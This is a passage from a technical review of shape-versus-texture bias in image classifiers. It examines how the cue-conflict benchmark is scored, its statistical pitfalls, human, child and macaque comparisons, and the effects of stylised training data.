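With the average, "dog" wins only if the dog classes together get more than 50 times as much probability as the elephant classes. For example, if a network gives 97% to border collie and 2% to Indian elephant, its answer is still "elephant", because the averages are 0.97% for "dog" and 1% for "elephant".

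There is nevertheless a good argument for averaging, which Geirhos and colleagues trace to the appendix of the 2018 paper. ImageNet has roughly the same number of training photographs for each class. A well-trained network's probability for class $c$, given an image $x$, is therefore roughly proportional to how likely such an image is among pictures of that class. Let $K$ be one of the 16 categories, $n_K$ the number of ImageNet classes in it, and $\pi_K$ the probability of that category before anyone has seen the image. If the classes within a category are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

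$$p(K \mid x) \propto \pi_K \cdot \frac{1}{n_K}\sum_{c \in K} p(c \mid x)$$

If all 16 categories are equally likely beforehand, each $\pi_K$ is 1/16 and the answer is the category with the highest average. If $\pi_K$ is proportional to $n_K$, the two cancel and the answer is the category with the highest sum. Summing therefore assumes that dogs are about 50 times as common as elephants, as they are in ImageNet. In the original cue-conflict set they are equally common, because each category supplies the shape of 75 conflict images and the texture of another 75. The border collie loses because any single breed of dog is very unlikely beforehand when all categories are equally likely.

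The argument is sound for an image with one correct category if the network's probabilities are well calibrated. But a cue-conflict image has no correct category, and CNNs are often overconfident on images unlike those they were trained on. So averaging is the better default, though other rules are defensible.

The choice of merging rule probably affects the overall score less than the example suggests. Summing favours "dog" whether the dog is the shape or the texture, so some of the errors cancel. Hermann and colleagues, who summed, tested trained networks downloaded from PyTorch, a software library, and obtained scores of 26.9% for AlexNet, 10% for VGG-16 and 22.1% for ResNet-50. Geirhos's team had published 25.3%, 9.2% and 22.1% for PyTorch versions of the same designs. Hermann's team suggests that different random starting settings may explain the differences, but the merging rule is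 a likelier explanation if both teams downloaded the same files. Either way, the differences are under two percentage points, though scores for single categories, such as "dog", could differ by much more.

### The ratio

Let $N_s$ be the number of images for which the answer is the shape category, $N_t$ the number for which it is the texture category, and $N$ the number of all conflict images. Shape match and texture match are the shares of all images:

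$$S = \frac{N_s}{N} \qquad T = \frac{N_t}{N}$$

The shape-bias score leaves out every image for which the answer was neither:

$$B = \frac{N_s}{N_s + N_t} = \frac{S}{S + T}$$

Researchers usually call a network shape-biased if $B$ is above 50% and texture-biased if it is below. In one of the experiments by Hermann and colleagues, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a shape match of 11.7% and a texture match of 48.4%. Its score is

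$$B = \frac{11.7}{11.7 + 48.4} = \frac{11.7}{60.1} = 19.5\%$$

That is about 140 images with shape answers and 581 with texture answers. The other 479 images, or 39.9%, do not affect the score. A reader who sees only "19.5% shape, 80.5% texture" would probably assume that the network gave the texture category for four images in five, but it did so for slightly less than half.

Geirhos and colleagues left out images where the answer matched neither cue because they wanted to know which cue decides the answer when at least one is recognised. Many of their images were hard to recognise at all. If "neither" counted against shape, a network would look texture-biased just for failing on bad images.

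The images dropped because they got neither a shape nor a texture answer are not a random sample. They differ from network to network, and between networks and people, so each score is based on a different set of images. If one network can recognize only the images with a bold outline, it will get a high score on those, even if a second network would have given the same answers on them. Comparing the two networks only on images for which both gave a shape or texture answer would remove this problem, but would leave fewer images to compare.

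Some of the dropped answers also reflect one of the cues. If an image has the shape of a truck and the texture of a cat, and the network answers "car", the answer counts as neither shape nor texture, although it almost certainly came from the shape. An answer of "dog" for the same image would probably have come from the fur. Several of the 16 categories are similar in this way, including bear, cat and dog.

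### Different networks with the same score

Kim and colleagues object that the ratio does not measure how well a network recognises either cue. A network with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers scores 80%, the same as a network with 80% shape answers and 20% texture answers.

Their example is invented, but Hermann and colleagues provide real ones. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on several tasks, some of which don't use ImageNet's labels. In the rotation task, the network sees a photograph turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and has to identify the angle. In the exemplar task, it has to represent differently cropped or recoloured copies of one photograph as similar. Hermann's team then froze the convolutional layers and trained new final layers with the ordinary ImageNet labels, so that every network could name objects. The last column but one follows from the others:

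| Network and training task | Shape match | Texture match | Neither | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, labels | 17.5% | 41.2% | 41.3% | 29.8% |
| AlexNet, exemplar | 12.6% | 29.5% | 57.9% | 29.9% |
| ResNet-50, labels | 13.5% | 48.2% | 38.3% | 21.9% |
| ResNet-50, rotation | 14.2% | 29.8% | 56.0% | 32.3% |

The two AlexNets have almost the same score because the exemplar version gave 28% fewer shape answers and 28% fewer texture answers than the version trained with labels, which left the ratio about the same. The exemplar network is worse at recognising these images by either cue. It is also worse on ordinary photographs, with an ImageNet accuracy of 37.2% compared with 57.0%.

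The rotation network scores ten points higher than the ResNet trained with labels, almost entirely because it gives fewer texture answers. Its texture match is 18.4 points lower (about 220 images), while its shape match is only 0.7 points higher (about eight images). Most of the lost texture answers became answers that match neither cue. The change in shape match alone would have raised the score from 21.9% to 22.8%, while the change in texture match alone would have raised it to 31.2%. The rotation network's ImageNet accuracy was 44.4%, compared with 75.8% for the network trained with labels.

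Hermann and colleagues describe the rotation network as less texture-biased, which is still correct because that is what the ratio measures. But it would be wrong to say that training on rotation taught the network to recognise shapes better. Hermann's team printed both match rates next to the score, and readers need them to tell these two claims apart.

### What guessing does to the score

A network that has lost the texture cue must still choose a category, so some of its answers will match the shape or the texture by chance. With 16 categories, a random guess matches the shape 6.25% of the time and the texture just as often, so the expected score from guessing is 50%. A network that gave the same answer to every image would also score 50%, since each category is the shape as often as it is the texture.

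This means that errors pull every score towards 50%. The size of the effect is easy to work out, though the figures here are a new calculation from Hermann and colleagues' match rates and not a published result. If a random share $g$ of a network's answers is replaced by guesses, the match rates become

$$S' = (1-g)S + \frac{g}{16} \qquad T' = (1-g)T + \frac{g}{16}$$

For the ResNet-50 with a score of 19.5%, this gives:

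| Answers replaced by guesses | Shape match | Texture match | Neither | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7% | 48.4% | 39.9% | 19.5% |
| A quarter | 10.3% | 37.9% | 51.8% | 21.4% |
| Half | 9.0% | 27.3% | 63.7% | 24.7% |
| Three quarters | 7.6% | 16.8% | 75.6% | 31.2% |
| Nine tenths | 6.8% | 10.5% | 82.7% | 39.4% |
| All | 6.25% | 6.25% | 87.5% | 50.0% |

The score doubles while the network gets steadily worse at recognising shapes. It rises slowly at first, so moderate guessing distorts it little. The distortion becomes serious when a network answers "neither" for most images.

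The same reasoning gives a rough correction. If every answer that matched neither cue was a random guess, then for every 14 of these there should be about one lucky match to shape and one to texture. Subtracting the lucky matches lowers this ResNet-50's score from 19.5% to 16.3%. For the networks in the previous table, the corrected shape match is 10.8% for the ResNet-50 trained with labels and 10.2% for the one trained on rotation, so the rotation network's small gain in shape answers becomes a small loss. Real errors are not spread evenly over the categories, and this correction is probably too large, but it shows that luck could easily produce a difference of 0.7 points.

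Guessing may also explain a result that Kim and colleagues found puzzling. They tested ResNets after quantisation, which stores a network's internal numbers with fewer bits to save memory. As they reduced the number of bits from 32 to 2, accuracy on ImageNet fell but the shape-bias score on the original cue-conflict set rose. Kim's team treats this as a failure of the benchmark, since it is hard to see why lower precision should make a network rely more on shape. A texture-biased network that makes more and more random errors would show this pattern. If guessing is the cause, the shape and texture match rates should both approach 6.25% as the number of bits falls. A shape match rate that rose well above its starting value would need another explanation.

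Guessing can't explain a shape-bias score above 50%, because it only moves scores toward 50%. It therefore lowers the score for people, whose answers mostly follow the shape. Geirhos and colleagues told their volunteers to guess if unsure, so the volunteers' score is, if anything, slightly too low.

### Sixteen categories or all the labels

Because the usual procedure ignores 773 classes, it can also record an answer that the network would not have given. If ResNet-50 had put indri first with 60% and Indian elephant second with 30%, the recorded answer would still have been "elephant". Kim and colleagues call such answers distorted predictions and argue that a test should use every label the network has learned.

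In the reported comparison, CNNs choosing from all labels matched the shape on an average of 4% of images and the texture on 21%. With the restricted set, they matched the shape on 20% and the texture on 30%. If these figures are right, most shape answers in the usual test appear only because the scoring excludes the label the network ranked highest.

The restricted pair is doubtful, however, because it implies a score of about 40%. Of the 14 CNNs in the paper's table of architectures, 13 have restricted scores below 30% and one scores 50%. No plausible weighting of those scores averages 40%. Hermann and colleagues, who also used 16 categories, found shape matches of 8 to 16% and texture matches of 42 to 60% for four CNNs with ordinary training. In their results, 32 to 42% of answers matched neither, rather than half. The full-label pair implies a score of 16%, which fits the individual networks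 well.

The scores themselves are a better guide to what the restriction does. The last network in this selection from Kim and colleagues had adversarial training, which means that it learned from photographs with small changes to the pixels designed to mislead it:

| Network | Score with all labels | Score with 16 categories |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet-17 | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| VGG-11 | 7.5% | 10.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 19.4% | 22.2% |
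| AlexNet | 20.0% | 26.4% |
| Inception v3 | 55.8% | 50.4% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 90.3% | 73.8% |

For all 14 CNNs in the comparison of architectures, the restriction moved the score closer to 50%. Scores below 50% rose, and the only one above 50%, that of Inception v3, fell. This would be expected if many of the extra answers are close to guesses. When the network's most probable label is outside the 16 categories, the answer depends on the small probabilities left inside them, which follow neither cue very closely. The score changes by more than 16 points for the adversarially trained network, but by only a few points for most ordinary CNNs. Those smaller changes are about as large as some unexplained differences in the paper, where the full-label score of the same ResNet-50 is 19.4% in one table and 17.8% in another.

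Restricting networks to the 16 categories is the better choice when comparing them with people. The volunteers could choose only from 16 icons, so they too had to click on something when none seemed to fit. Giving a network 1,000 options would make the comparison unfair in a different way. This reason does not apply to comparisons among networks, where the full set shows more accurately how each network would classify an image in normal use. Researchers could also easily report how much of the total probability went to the 16 categories, which would show how much the restriction matters for a given network.

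### Scoring by rank

All these rules look only at the winning answer. A network that ranks the shape second gets the same result as one that ranks it 900th. Kim and colleagues therefore replace the count of correct answers with a measure based on ranks, which search engineers use under the name mean reciprocal rank. For image $i$, let $r_{\text{shape},i}$ be the position of the correct shape label in the network's full ranking of labels, and $r_{\text{texture},i}$ the position of the correct texture label. For $N$ images of each kind, the two sensitivities are

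$$\text{Shape-Sens} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_{\text{shape},i}} \qquad \text{Texture-Sens} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_{\text{texture},i}}$$

An image scores 1 point if the network ranks the correct shape first, 1/2 if it ranks it second and 1/100 if it ranks it hundredth. A network that ranks the correct shape first, second and hundredth in three images has a shape sensitivity of (1 + 0.5 + 0.01)/3, or 0.50, compared with an accuracy of 0.33.

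The main advantage of having two numbers is that they distinguish a network that recognises both cues well from one that recognises neither. Lucky guesses also add very little to the scores. A random ranking of 1,000 single labels would score about 0.007 on average, whereas a guess among 16 categories is right 6.25% of the time. In the experiment with quantised networks, both sensitivities fell as the number of bits fell, which is more plausible than an increasing shape bias.

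Kim and colleagues also combine the two sensitivities into a shape preference, which is the shape sensitivity divided by the sum of both. Like the earlier ratio, it doesn't show how large its two parts are, so it stays the same if both sensitivities fall by half. Anyone who uses the method should therefore look at the sensitivities first.

Ranks have drawbacks too. Dropping from first to second place lowers the score by 0.5, and dropping from second to hundredth lowers it by 0.49, but no fact about vision justifies these amounts. A high rank does not show that the cue influenced the answer, which is what the original test was meant to measure. Only one of the two labels on a cue-conflict image can come first, so a network that recognised both cues perfectly and always preferred texture would have a sensitivity of 1 for texture and 0.5 for shape. Kim's team avoids this by showing the cues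 in separate images, but then the images no longer contain a conflict. The merging problem also returns, because the categories are again groups of ImageNet classes, and a larger group has more chances of a high rank.

### Scoring without labels

Tartaglini and colleagues use no class labels. Their procedure copies the "dax" test for children. Each trial uses an anchor image, a shape match and a texture match. If the anchor is a cat with elephant skin, the shape match might be the same cat with the texture of clocks, and the texture match a bottle with the same elephant skin. The shape match must use the same source picture for its shape as the anchor, and the texture match the same source picture for its texture, so a different photograph of a cat doesn't count.

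The network processes each image up to its second-to-last layer, whose responses form a long list of numbers called an embedding. The similarity of two embeddings $a$ and $b$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_k a_k b_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k a_k^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k b_k^2}}$$

Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, with (3, 1) for the anchor, (1, 2) for the shape match and (2, 1) for the texture match. The similarity to the anchor is 5/√50, or 0.71, for the shape match and 7/√50, or 0.99, for the texture match, so this is a texture decision. The score is the number of shape decisions divided by the number of trials. Tartaglini's team built 28 such triplets for each of the 1,200 conflict images, or 33,600 triplets, and repeated the procedure three times with new selections. Two other measures of similarity gave much the same results.

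The triplet method keeps every trial, doesn't require merging classes, and works for networks without an ImageNet classifier and for objects that have no name. But because it forces a choice between two options, it can't show when the network recognised neither. An untrained ResNet-50 with random filters can't recognise anything, yet it slightly favoured shape in this test on the original images. The triplets also measure similarity between embeddings, which can depend on properties that the final layer doesn't use to classify the object.

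The change of method has a large effect on the score. For an ordinary ResNet-50 on the original images, Tartaglini and colleagues obtained only 2%, compared with about 20% in the classification test. One likely reason is that the texture match takes its texture from the same source as the anchor and is covered in it, background included, so the two images look alike almost everywhere. A triplet score and a classification score are not on the same scale, so a difference between them is not evidence that two networks differ.

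### Which figures to publish

Researchers should report shape match and texture match with every shape-bias score, because readers can use them to calculate both the score and the share of dropped images, but can't recover them from the score alone. Accuracy on ordinary photographs is also useful, because the score of a network that has become worse at everything will tend to move towards 50%.

Leaving in the 80 images without a conflict can inflate the shape-bias score. If the ResNet-50 from the worked example names all 80 correctly and the program counts each as both a shape and a texture answer, the score rises from 19.5% to 25.0%, with 220 shape answers and 661 texture answers. If the program checks the shape first and counts them only as shape answers, the score rises to 27.5%. Both changes are larger than many that researchers report for new training methods.

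The score also needs a margin of error. If the images were independent, a score of 19.5% from 721 usable answers would have a 95% margin of about three points in either direction. The real margin is wider because all 1,200 images are made from the same 48 texture pictures and 160 object pictures. Randomly resampling these source pictures, rather than the finished images, would give a more accurate estimate. The margin for a single category is much wider still, because only about 45 of its 75 images give a usable answer.

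A full report of the result for Hermann and colleagues' ResNet-50 can be short. The test used 1,200 conflict images and summed the model's probabilities within each of 16 categories. The model chose the shape category for 11.7% of the images, the texture category for 48.4%, and neither for 39.9%, which gives a shape-bias score of 19.5%. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 76.6%.

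## What people and ImageNet-trained CNNs answered

In the 2019 study, ten people and four CNNs classified the original cue-conflict set. The volunteers were 20 to 29 years old, and each classified all 1,280 images in one session. They chose the shape far more often than the texture, and all four networks did the opposite. Later tests have confirmed the result for the networks, but the result for people is harder to interpret because it depends on how well they could see the textures.

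### The experiment with people

Geirhos and colleagues seated each volunteer in a dark cabin with a chin rest 107 cm from the screen. Each trial began with a small square that marked where to look. After 300 milliseconds, an image about 5.6 cm wide replaced the square, followed by random noise for 200 milliseconds. Then a grid of 16 icons appeared, one for each category, and the volunteer had 1.5 seconds to click on one. If they clicked more than once, only the last click counted.

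The image stayed on the screen for 300 milliseconds according to the paper's main text, but 200 according to its appendix. The appendix is probably right, because the trial length it gives, 2,200 milliseconds, adds up only if the image was shown for 200. *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann, 2023) also gives 200 milliseconds for the earlier experiments.

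The short exposure and the noise were meant to make the comparison with CNNs fair. The four networks process an image once, from the first layer to the last. In the human brain, later visual areas also send signals back to earlier ones, and the noise limits this feedback by replacing the image almost immediately.

Before the experiment, the volunteers named all 16 categories and practised on 320 ordinary photographs. If they chose the wrong category, they heard a low beep and saw the right one highlighted. They got no such feedback on the cue-conflict images. For these, the researchers asked them to "click on the object category that you see in the presented image" and explained that they wanted a subjective impression and that there was no right or wrong answer.

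Geirhos and colleagues call these instructions neutral, and the wording mentions neither shape nor texture. But participants were asked to name an object, and most people would probably call a cat with elephant skin a cat. The practice photographs may also have favored shape, since they trained people to name the thing in the picture. Repetition should have helped with the textures, though, because each texture picture appears more than three times as often as each object picture.

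### The scores

The volunteers' shape-bias score was 95.9%, or about 23 shape answers for every texture answer. The networks scored between 17.2% and 42.9%. The table sets these scores beside those that Hermann and colleagues later obtained for three of the same designs, which they had trained themselves with standard methods:

| | Score in 2019 | Score in Hermann and colleagues | Shape match | Texture match |
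|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | – | – | – |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 28.2% | 16.4% | 41.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | – | – | – |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 11.2% | 7.6% | 60.1% |

The match rates are for the networks in the later study. Both teams found AlexNet to be the least texture-biased of the three and VGG-16 the most, but the exact scores were less stable. AlexNet's was almost 15 points lower in the later study, although the network's design was the same. The 2019 team had downloaded AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG-16 in versions made for Caffe, an older software library, and ResNet-50 from PyTorch. The PyTorch versions of AlexNet and VGG-16 scored much closer to the later figures. A score therefore describes one trained network, not every network with the same design, and the 42.9% for AlexNet probably makes CNNs look closer to people than they usually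 are.

To check whether the result held beyond these four designs, Geirhos and colleagues tested three more networks and found that all were texture-biased. They used ResNet-152, which has about three times as many layers as ResNet-50; DenseNet-121, which they chose as a very wide network; and SqueezeNet, which is very compact.

To check whether the bias depended on the training data, Geirhos and colleagues also compared two copies of ResNet-101, one trained on ImageNet and the other on Open Images, a different large collection of labelled photographs. The texture bias was similar in both. Open Images has a single class for each of the 16 categories, though it calls keyboard "computer keyboard", so the bias of the network trained on it can't come from how the scoring merges classes, such as by adding up or averaging dozens of dog breeds. It could still come from something the two collections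 share, since both consist of photographs in which an object's texture usually goes with its shape.

### When people were told which cue to use

Two more groups of ten people saw the same images with different instructions. One group had to ignore the textures and click on the shape category, and the other had to do the reverse.

The group with the shape instruction answered almost exactly like the group with the neutral one, and their median response times were nearly identical, at 827 and 828 milliseconds. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that people use shape by default. The group with the texture instruction took longer, with a median of 942 milliseconds, and still showed a substantial shape bias. Geirhos and colleagues take this as evidence that people find it extremely difficult to ignore shape, even when they try.

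In the reanalysis by Hermann and colleagues, the texture group picked the right texture on only 14.2% of trials, compared with 6.25% expected from guessing. If people guessed at random whenever they failed to recognise the texture, they recognised it on about 8% of trials. The true figure is probably between 8% and 14%, because many of the wrong answers were shape answers rather than random guesses.

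Hermann and colleagues mention this as a weakness of the images, which suggests a different reading from that of Geirhos and colleagues. People may have clicked on the shape because they could not tell what the texture was, rather than because they failed to ignore the shape.

People named nearly all of the original texture photographs correctly, so the difficulty must have arisen when style transfer applied the textures to other objects. Either the transfer damaged the textures or the new shapes made them harder to recognize.

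People may miss textures because the textures are hard to make out or because the shape interferes, and there is evidence for both explanations. In the survey by Kim and colleagues, people missed more than half of the textures even though they could report both cues. The volunteers in the 2019 study did much worse, and the brief exposure and interference from the shape probably each explain part of the gap. The slower responses also point to interference, though people may slow down just as much when a texture is hard to make out.

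Researchers could separate the two explanations by using style transfer to put the same textures on meaningless blobs and asking people to name the textures under the same time limits. If people still failed, the problem would be the textures themselves, and otherwise it would be the competing shape.

The match between the two groups fits two explanations equally well. People may prefer shape by default, or they may be unable to identify the textures. In either case they would already answer by shape, so instructing the shape group to do so should change nothing.

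### Did the icons suggest the answer?

The volunteers answered by clicking on icons that were simple drawings of objects, and Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that these drawings may have influenced their choices. People may have recognised both the cat and the elephant skin, been unsure which one the task was about, and chosen the cat because its icon resembled what they had just seen. Burgert and colleagues raise the same objection, noting that the icons show global shape, much like silhouettes. They expect the effect to be largest when people are unsure which cue to use. Using written names instead of icons would have favoured neither cue.

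The control groups partly test this objection. If the icons only settled choices that people were unsure about, a clear instruction to use texture should have removed the uncertainty and made texture answers common. Texture answers did not become common, which counts against this mildest version of the objection. It doesn't rule out a stronger version, because the texture group used the same icons, and an icon that looked like the shape could have led people in that group to click on it too.

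Volunteers had little difficulty matching a texture to an outline icon. To answer "elephant" to a close-up of elephant skin, they had to match a surface to a drawing of a whole animal. They classified such texture photographs almost without error, with a median response time of 769 milliseconds, compared with 772 for photographs of whole objects. If the icons had an effect, it was on images where a shape competed with the texture.

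The icons can change the choice between the two cues only if a person has recognised both, which limits how much they could have affected the score. Kim's survey allows a rough estimate, although nobody has published this calculation. Its participants named the shape correctly in 78% of cases and the texture in 42%. If the two were independent, people would recognise both cues in 33% of images, only the shape in 45%, only the texture in 9%, and neither in the remaining 13%. Leaving out lucky guesses, the score then depends on what people do when they recognise both:

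| Answer when both cues are recognised | Shape answers | Texture answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the shape | 78% | 9% | 89% |
| Each cue half the time | 62% | 26% | 71% |
| Always the texture | 45% | 42% | 52% |

Even people who chose the texture whenever they recognised it would have scored about 52%, so the icons can't be the reason that people scored above 50%. But this estimate also means that the score is weak evidence of people's preferences, because a texture bias in people would have been nearly impossible to detect with these images.

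The actual score of 95.9% is higher than any in the table. The most likely reason is that the volunteers, who saw each image for a fifth of a second, recognised fewer textures than the survey participants did. That would leave even fewer images on which the icons could have made a difference.

Repeating the 2019 experiment with a grid of written names instead of icons would directly test whether the icons affected people's answers, and would take ten people less than an hour each. Burgert and colleagues tested 20 people using written names in alphabetical order, with an added button for unclear images. But their images were photographs with one cue weakened, so the two cues never conflicted, and we can't tell from the answers whether icons matter when they do.

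### Children and adolescents

If people learn to rely on shape over many years, young children should give more texture answers than adults. Huber and colleagues tested this with three adults and 52 children and adolescents aged 4 to 15 from schools in Bern. They mixed 240 of the original images, 15 per category, with 160 ordinary colour photographs to keep the task easy to understand.

The researchers also adapted the procedure for children. The image stayed on the screen for 300 milliseconds, and everyone had unlimited time to answer but was asked to respond quickly. The children pointed to one of 16 icons on a printed sheet, and the experimenter entered the answer. To keep the children interested, the researchers turned the task into a game in which each child played a spy, detective, scientist or safari guide and collected coins and stars. After every 20 images, the children could stop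 or go on.

The preprint of the study, *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (2022), lists the exact scores, including those of two CNNs trained on ImageNet:

| Group or network | Participants | Shape-bias score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 6 years | 21 | 87.6% |
| 7 to 9 years | 11 | 90.9% |
| 10 to 12 years | 12 | 93.5% |
| 13 to 15 years | 8 | 93.2% |
| Adults | 3 | 96.7% |
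| VGG-19 | – | 8.0% |
| ResNeXt-101 | – | 25.5% |

The youngest children were far closer to the adults than to either network. Huber and colleagues see no evidence that people change their strategy as they grow up. VGG-19 had the lowest score, perhaps partly because the style transfer algorithm used the same architecture to make the images. That can't be the whole explanation, since ResNeXt-101 was also clearly texture-biased.

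The adults had 100 milliseconds longer to look at each image than the 2019 volunteers and unlimited time to answer, but their score was almost the same. The 1.5-second limit on answering in 2019 therefore probably didn't cause the preference for shape, although three adults are too few to be sure.

The scores do rise with age, however. Texture answers made up 12.4% of the usable answers in the youngest group and 3.3% in the adults. Young children make more mistakes, and random mistakes pull the score towards 50%, but this probably doesn't explain the whole difference. If the adults gave a shape or texture answer to between 60% and 80% of the images, random guessing could lower an adult score to the youngest group's level only if more than half of those children's answers were guesses. That seems too many, because these children recognised airplanes and cars nearly as well as adults did on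 undistorted photographs in the study's other experiments.

Vocabulary is a more likely explanation. In the same experiments, children aged 4 to 6 recognised only 36% of the clocks, compared with 97% for adults, and also had trouble with knives. A child who doesn't recognise a clock by its shape may turn to the fur that covers it and answer "cat". The child would give more texture answers without preferring texture. Huber and colleagues similarly attribute the younger children's lower accuracy to the number of categories they have learned. Comparing the age groups only on categories that every group knows well would show whether any difference remains.

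The study has the same weaknesses as the 2019 experiment because it used the same images and the same kind of icons. It also can't show how the preference begins, because the shape bias in learning new names appears at around two and the youngest children here were four. The study does show that the 2019 result was not limited to young adults, and that any learning the preference requires is largely complete by the time children start school.

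### Macaques

Tests on monkeys can help show whether this preference comes from primate vision in general. Rhesus macaques have a visual system much like the human one, but they don't learn names for objects. In *Revisiting shape versus texture bias in primate vision*, Zaidi and Kar (2024) trained two macaques to distinguish objects from ten categories in ordinary photographs, choosing between two answers on each trial. They then tested the monkeys on images from the original set, with and without a conflict.

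When shape and texture agreed, the monkeys chose correctly on 80% to 89% of trials, depending on the category. When the two conflicted, the results varied widely. For elephant shapes with chair texture, the monkeys chose the shape on 14% of trials. Guessing between two answers would give 50%, so they usually chose the other answer, as they would if they were following the texture and "chair" was the alternative.

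Zaidi and Kar conclude that macaques rely on shape less consistently than people do, and that how much they rely on it depends on the particular combination of shape and texture. The example of the elephant and the chairs warrants some caution because it is extreme and the monkeys may have recognised the small chairs in the texture by their shape.

The monkeys' results also can't be compared directly with people's, because the monkeys chose between two answers and the people among 16. The monkeys had also learned the task, much as a CNN does, from photographs in which shape and texture always agreed, so either cue would have earned them a reward. People already had years of experience naming objects. The difference between the species might therefore come from what they have learned rather than how they see.

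Brain recordings also suggest that texture matters a good deal to macaques. *Texture bias in primate ventral visual cortex* measured the responses of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing that is important for recognising objects. The experiment used a new set of objects that varied separately in shape, texture and pose. The neurons responded to both shape and texture, but the researchers could decode texture more accurately from their activity. They also compared the activity for one image with the activity for two others, one with the same shape and one with the same texture. The activity was consistently more similar for the images that shared a texture. This comparison is close to the triplet test that Tartaglini and colleagues used on networks, with neural activity in place of an embedding.

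These recordings don't show what a monkey would choose, since the rest of the brain may give more weight to the shape information that the same neurons carry. But Zaidi and Kar found that the activity they recorded in the inferior temporal cortex partly predicted which cue-conflict images their monkeys would get wrong, with a consistency of 0.36.

Two monkeys are not enough to settle the matter, but the results so far give no reason to think that all primates prefer shape as strongly as people seem to. Macaques may fall somewhere between people and CNNs, so the gap between those two may not simply be a difference between biological and artificial vision, as researchers often assume. Since children already favour shape strongly at the age of four, the human preference must come either from something specific to human vision or from the first few years of life, when children learn what things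 are called. Training macaques to group objects by shape across many textures, then retesting them on the same images, would show how much of the difference between macaques and people experience can remove.

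## What training and architecture do to the score

The difference between macaques and people may come partly from what each has learned. This idea is easier to test in CNNs because the experimenter controls every training image. ResNet-50 scored 22% on the original cue-conflict set after training on ImageNet and 81% after training on altered photographs. Geirhos's and Hermann's teams both concluded that the texture bias comes mainly from the training data. A 2026 position paper attributes it to the design of the networks instead.

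### Training on stylised photographs

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that CNNs rely on texture because texture is enough to classify ImageNet images. They therefore built Stylized-ImageNet, in which every ImageNet photograph is redrawn in the style of a painting picked at random from a collection of 79,434. A lemur, for example, keeps its outline and larger parts but takes on the painting's colours and brushstrokes, which carry no information about the class.

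The algorithm that made the test images was too slow for this. At an hour per picture, 1.3 million training photographs would have kept one graphics processor busy for about 150 years. Geirhos and colleagues used AdaIN (adaptive instance normalisation), a faster method by Xun Huang and Serge Belongie. It runs the photograph and the painting through the lower layers of VGG-19 and adjusts each filter's responses to the photograph until they have the same mean and spread as its responses to the painting. If $F_{ij}$ is the response of filter $i$ at position $j$ of the photograph, $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of that filter's responses to the photograph, and $\mu'_i$ and $\sigma'_i$ are those for the painting, the adjusted response is

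$$\hat{F}_{ij} = \sigma'_i\,\frac{F_{ij}-\mu_i}{\sigma_i} + \mu'_i$$

A second network, trained in advance, turns the adjusted responses back into a picture in a single pass. AdaIN was chosen for its speed, and because making the training and test images with different methods would keep the result from depending on one method.

The researchers took a ResNet-50 that had already learned ImageNet and trained it on the stylised version for 60 epochs, or passes through the data. Its shape-bias score rose from 22% to 81%, and in many categories it was almost as high as people's. They also trained networks on both versions together:

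| Training images | Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet | Top-5 accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 92.9% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 60.2% | 82.6% |
| Both | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Both, then ImageNet again | 76.7% | 93.3% |

The network in the second row scored 81% for shape bias but lost 16 points of top-1 accuracy. The network in the last row gained a little accuracy, but the paper gives no shape-bias score for it. Its final round of training on ordinary photographs may well have restored much of the texture bias, so the table does not show that one network can have both a high shape bias and better accuracy.

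Geirhos and colleagues also cite the 82.6% as evidence that features learned from stylised images work well on photographs. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the network started from ImageNet weights and may have kept some of what it learned there.

To check that small patches no longer suffice, they also trained BagNets on the stylised images. Each network was tested on the same kind of image it was trained on. From ImageNet to Stylized-ImageNet, top-5 accuracy fell from 70.0% to 10.0% for patches of 9 × 9 pixels and from 86.4% to 48.9% for patches of 33 × 33. An unrestricted ResNet-50 fell only from 92.9% to 79.0%, so larger regions matter much more on Stylized-ImageNet. But 48.9% is far above the 0.5% expected from guessing, so a good deal of local shape survives. A network can use it to improve on these images without learning anything about an object's overall outline.

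### Does practice with style transfer inflate the gain?

The network that scored 81% was trained on stylised images, and the test images are also stylised. It might have learned to ignore whatever style transfer adds, without relying any more on shape in other images.

The two style transfer methods are also not fully independent, because both copy a style by matching statistics of VGG-19's filter responses. Familiarity with such images clearly helps, since a ResNet-50 trained only on photographs reached just 16.4% top-5 accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet.

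On the other hand, the training styles came from paintings, so the network was not trained to ignore the test textures, such as elephant skin or a wall of clocks. Geirhos and colleagues also found that it gave more shape answers than the ordinary ResNet-50 on filled silhouettes, which involve no style transfer.

Hermann and colleagues raised a ResNet-50's score to 62.2% without any stylised training images, which is the best evidence that practice with style transfer is not the whole explanation. The same network had a top-5 accuracy of only 28.4% on Stylized-ImageNet, so a network can favour shape on the original set but classify stylised images poorly. Practice could still explain some of the gap between 62% and 81%.

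### Learning shape when only shape works

Hermann and colleagues first asked whether CNNs have difficulty learning shape. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 from scratch on images with conflicting cues, once with the shape as the correct label and once with the texture, so the cat with elephant skin was labeled "cat" in one task and "elephant" in the other. If CNNs were poorly suited to shape, they should have needed more images or more time to learn the shape task.

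The experiments used three kinds of image. The first was the original cue-conflict set, with about 716 images for training and the rest for testing. When the network had to name the shape, the pictures that supplied the shapes in the test images had not supplied shapes in training, and the same rule applied to texture. The second kind was Navon figures, named after the psychologist David Navon, in which many copies of a small letter form a different large one, such as an H made of little S's. The third treated the class of an ImageNet photograph as its shape and a corruption such as fog or motion blur as its texture, which is a very loose use of the word "texture".

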